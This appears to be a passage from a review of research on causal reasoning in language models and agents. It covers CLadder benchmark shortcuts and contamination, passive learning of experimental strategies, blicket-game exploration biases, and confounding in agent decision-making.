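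The earliest models scored slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0%, o3-mini 92.2% and OpenAI's o1 89.0% on 100 questions, but that sample is too small to rank them. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and also found that current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%, but they doubt that these scores show causal reasoning.

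Their most damaging finding is that a model could pass many of the questions about the average effect of a treatment without ever adjusting for a confounder. These questions give the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then the probability with it, and ask whether $do(\text{treatment})$ would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers in the question gives the right answer almost every time. In the clinic, a model using this shortcut would compare 0.70 with 0.56 and wrongly conclude that the drug doesn't help.

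Other question types also contain patterns that help predict the answers. A random forest, a simple classifier that does no causal reasoning, reached 87% accuracy after training on superficial features of the questions. Clarke and colleagues also trained four language models that had probably not seen CLadder. Their accuracy started at 52% to 64%, and all four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

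Newly generated questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but it can still learn the generator's patterns. CLadder has been public since 2023 and many copies exist online, so recent models may have trained on it. Clarke and colleagues cite a report that o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked, but they can't confirm contamination because companies don't publish their training data.

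They then removed information that a formal calculation needs. Removing the background conditions and the graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. Without some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above guessing. Small changes in wording sometimes mattered more. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but was almost never right after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question, it was right only 8% of the time.

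These experiments show that one can answer many CLadder questions without causal reasoning, but the models may still sometimes reason causally. A model that doesn't see the graph might guess a plausible one from the variable names. Earlier tests found that replacing the nouns with nonsense words made almost no difference, which suggests that the models weren't simply recalling facts about familiar things.

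The comparison with CounterBench, a newer benchmark of counterfactual questions, is also hard to interpret. Leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on it, no better than guessing, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. If the language models had learned the same shortcuts as the random forest, they should have done well too. Clarke and colleagues infer that the language models rely on other patterns that don't carry over to CounterBench, but don't identify those patterns.

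### Separating arithmetic from causal errors

As Kasetty and colleagues note, estimating an effect from a written question requires a model to extract the graph, find the right formula and put in the numbers. A yes-or-no answer doesn't reveal which step went wrong. Suppose a model correctly adjusts for severity in the clinic, but miscalculates the recovery rate with the drug as 0.54 instead of 0.65. It will answer that the drug does not help, because the rate without it is 0.55. A model that makes the causal error of not adjusting for severity will compare 0.56 with 0.70 and give the same answer. A tester would have to mark the formula separately from the result to tell the two errors apart.

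Software can calculate 0.56 and 0.65 equally well, so the agent still has to know which quantity to ask for. *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents on causal data-science tasks. In one comparison, GPT-6's pass rate was 96.1% and GPT-5.5's was 81.0%. GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent, passing 94.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 70.6% in all three.

### Can passive training teach a model to experiment?

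In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to be a scientist by reading about other people's experiments. They concluded that it could learn a general strategy of experimenting first and then using the results to pursue a goal. The agent would discover new causal relations later, when it applied the strategy.

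To test this, they trained a neural network to imitate an expert in small simulated systems with five variables, $A$ to $E$. In each system, the expert set every variable in turn and watched what changed, then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most. The network never acted during training, and $D$ did not influence $E$, even indirectly, in any of the training systems.

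In the test systems, $D$ did influence $E$, and the network had to discover this through its own experiments. Its reward was close to the highest possible. Its choices were closer to the best policy than to any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever intervention had given the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, it also experimented correctly on combinations of relevant variables that it had never seen together. Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word, could extend such strategies to new cases when its prompt contained a few examples with explanations.

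The result refutes the claim that passive training can't teach active causal strategies, but it doesn't show how well language models learn them from ordinary text. The network learned passively, but from an unlimited supply of records of interventions by a nearly perfect expert. The expert used only information that the network could also see, which avoids the self-delusion described earlier. During the test, the network needed to be able to intervene, not just observe. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a less encouraging 2022 study, in which imitation-trained agents learned the causal structures in their training data but couldn't handle new ones.

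### Agents that must find out what works

That study used the blicket task, which developmental psychologists designed for children. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under an "or" rule, any one blicket is enough, while an "and" rule requires all of them together. The player tries combinations of objects to find out which ones are blickets.

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the task into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. An agent could add or remove one object at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then had to say whether each object was a blicket. Under the "or" rule, an agent only has to try each object alone. Under the "and" rule, no single object lights the machine, but an agent can put all the objects on, then remove and replace them one by one to see which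 removals turn the light off. Those objects are the blickets.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the other models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the "and" rule than under the "or" rule. A program that always chose the most informative next step solved every game, so the "and" rule isn't inherently harder. Some language models sometimes explored less efficiently than an agent making random moves.

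GX-Chen and colleagues then gave the models that program's experimental records, which contained enough information to identify the blickets. All the models improved under the "and" rule, so poor exploration had caused some of their errors. Only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, even though it had been one of the weaker explorers, which suggests that drawing the right conclusion from an experiment and choosing a good experiment are separate skills.

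The models' preference for "or" rules resembles that of human adults. After seeing evidence for an "and" rule, four-year-olds used it to judge a new, ambiguous case, while adults and most of the models still leaned towards "or". GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the bias from text written by adults, but they didn't test this. These adults had only watched demonstrations, and *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) finds that adults perform quite differently when they can choose their own tests. The resemblance also depends on the task. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people on questions about two causes of a common effect, and most of the models did not share the usual human errors.

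GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. They had the model list many hypotheses about the blickets and the rule, and treated them as equally likely. The model then chose steps that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, and crossed out those the results contradicted. With enough hypotheses at the start, it did as well under the "and" rule as under the "or" rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) looks for a related weakness by having models alternate between guesses and tests, and counting how often they choose a test that doesn't fit their current guess.

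### Do correct answers lead to correct choices?

The blicket game tests whether an agent can experiment, but not whether it can tell intervening from observing. Because the agent places every object itself, nothing confounds the results, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer.

*CausalGame* adds hidden biases and confounders. An agent plays a drone designer who must run experiments to find out what works. The 29 leading agents in the study consistently failed to work out the causal relations needed to solve the games. The theorems showing that robust agents must have learned a causal model don't apply to agents that fail in this way.

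*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much confounding affects an agent's predictions of the results of its acts. As confounding strength rose from 0 to 1, the average squared error of a model that predicted from sequences of past events increased from 0.043 to 16.3. The error of a model with the true causal graph stayed near 0.04.

But having the true graph was not enough for agents to choose well. On τ-bench, a test of agents that use software tools, agents with the true graph succeeded 45% of the time. Success rose to 75% when the researchers highlighted the current goal without changing the graph. So a wrong choice, like a wrong answer to a written question, doesn't prove that an agent has misunderstood what causes what.
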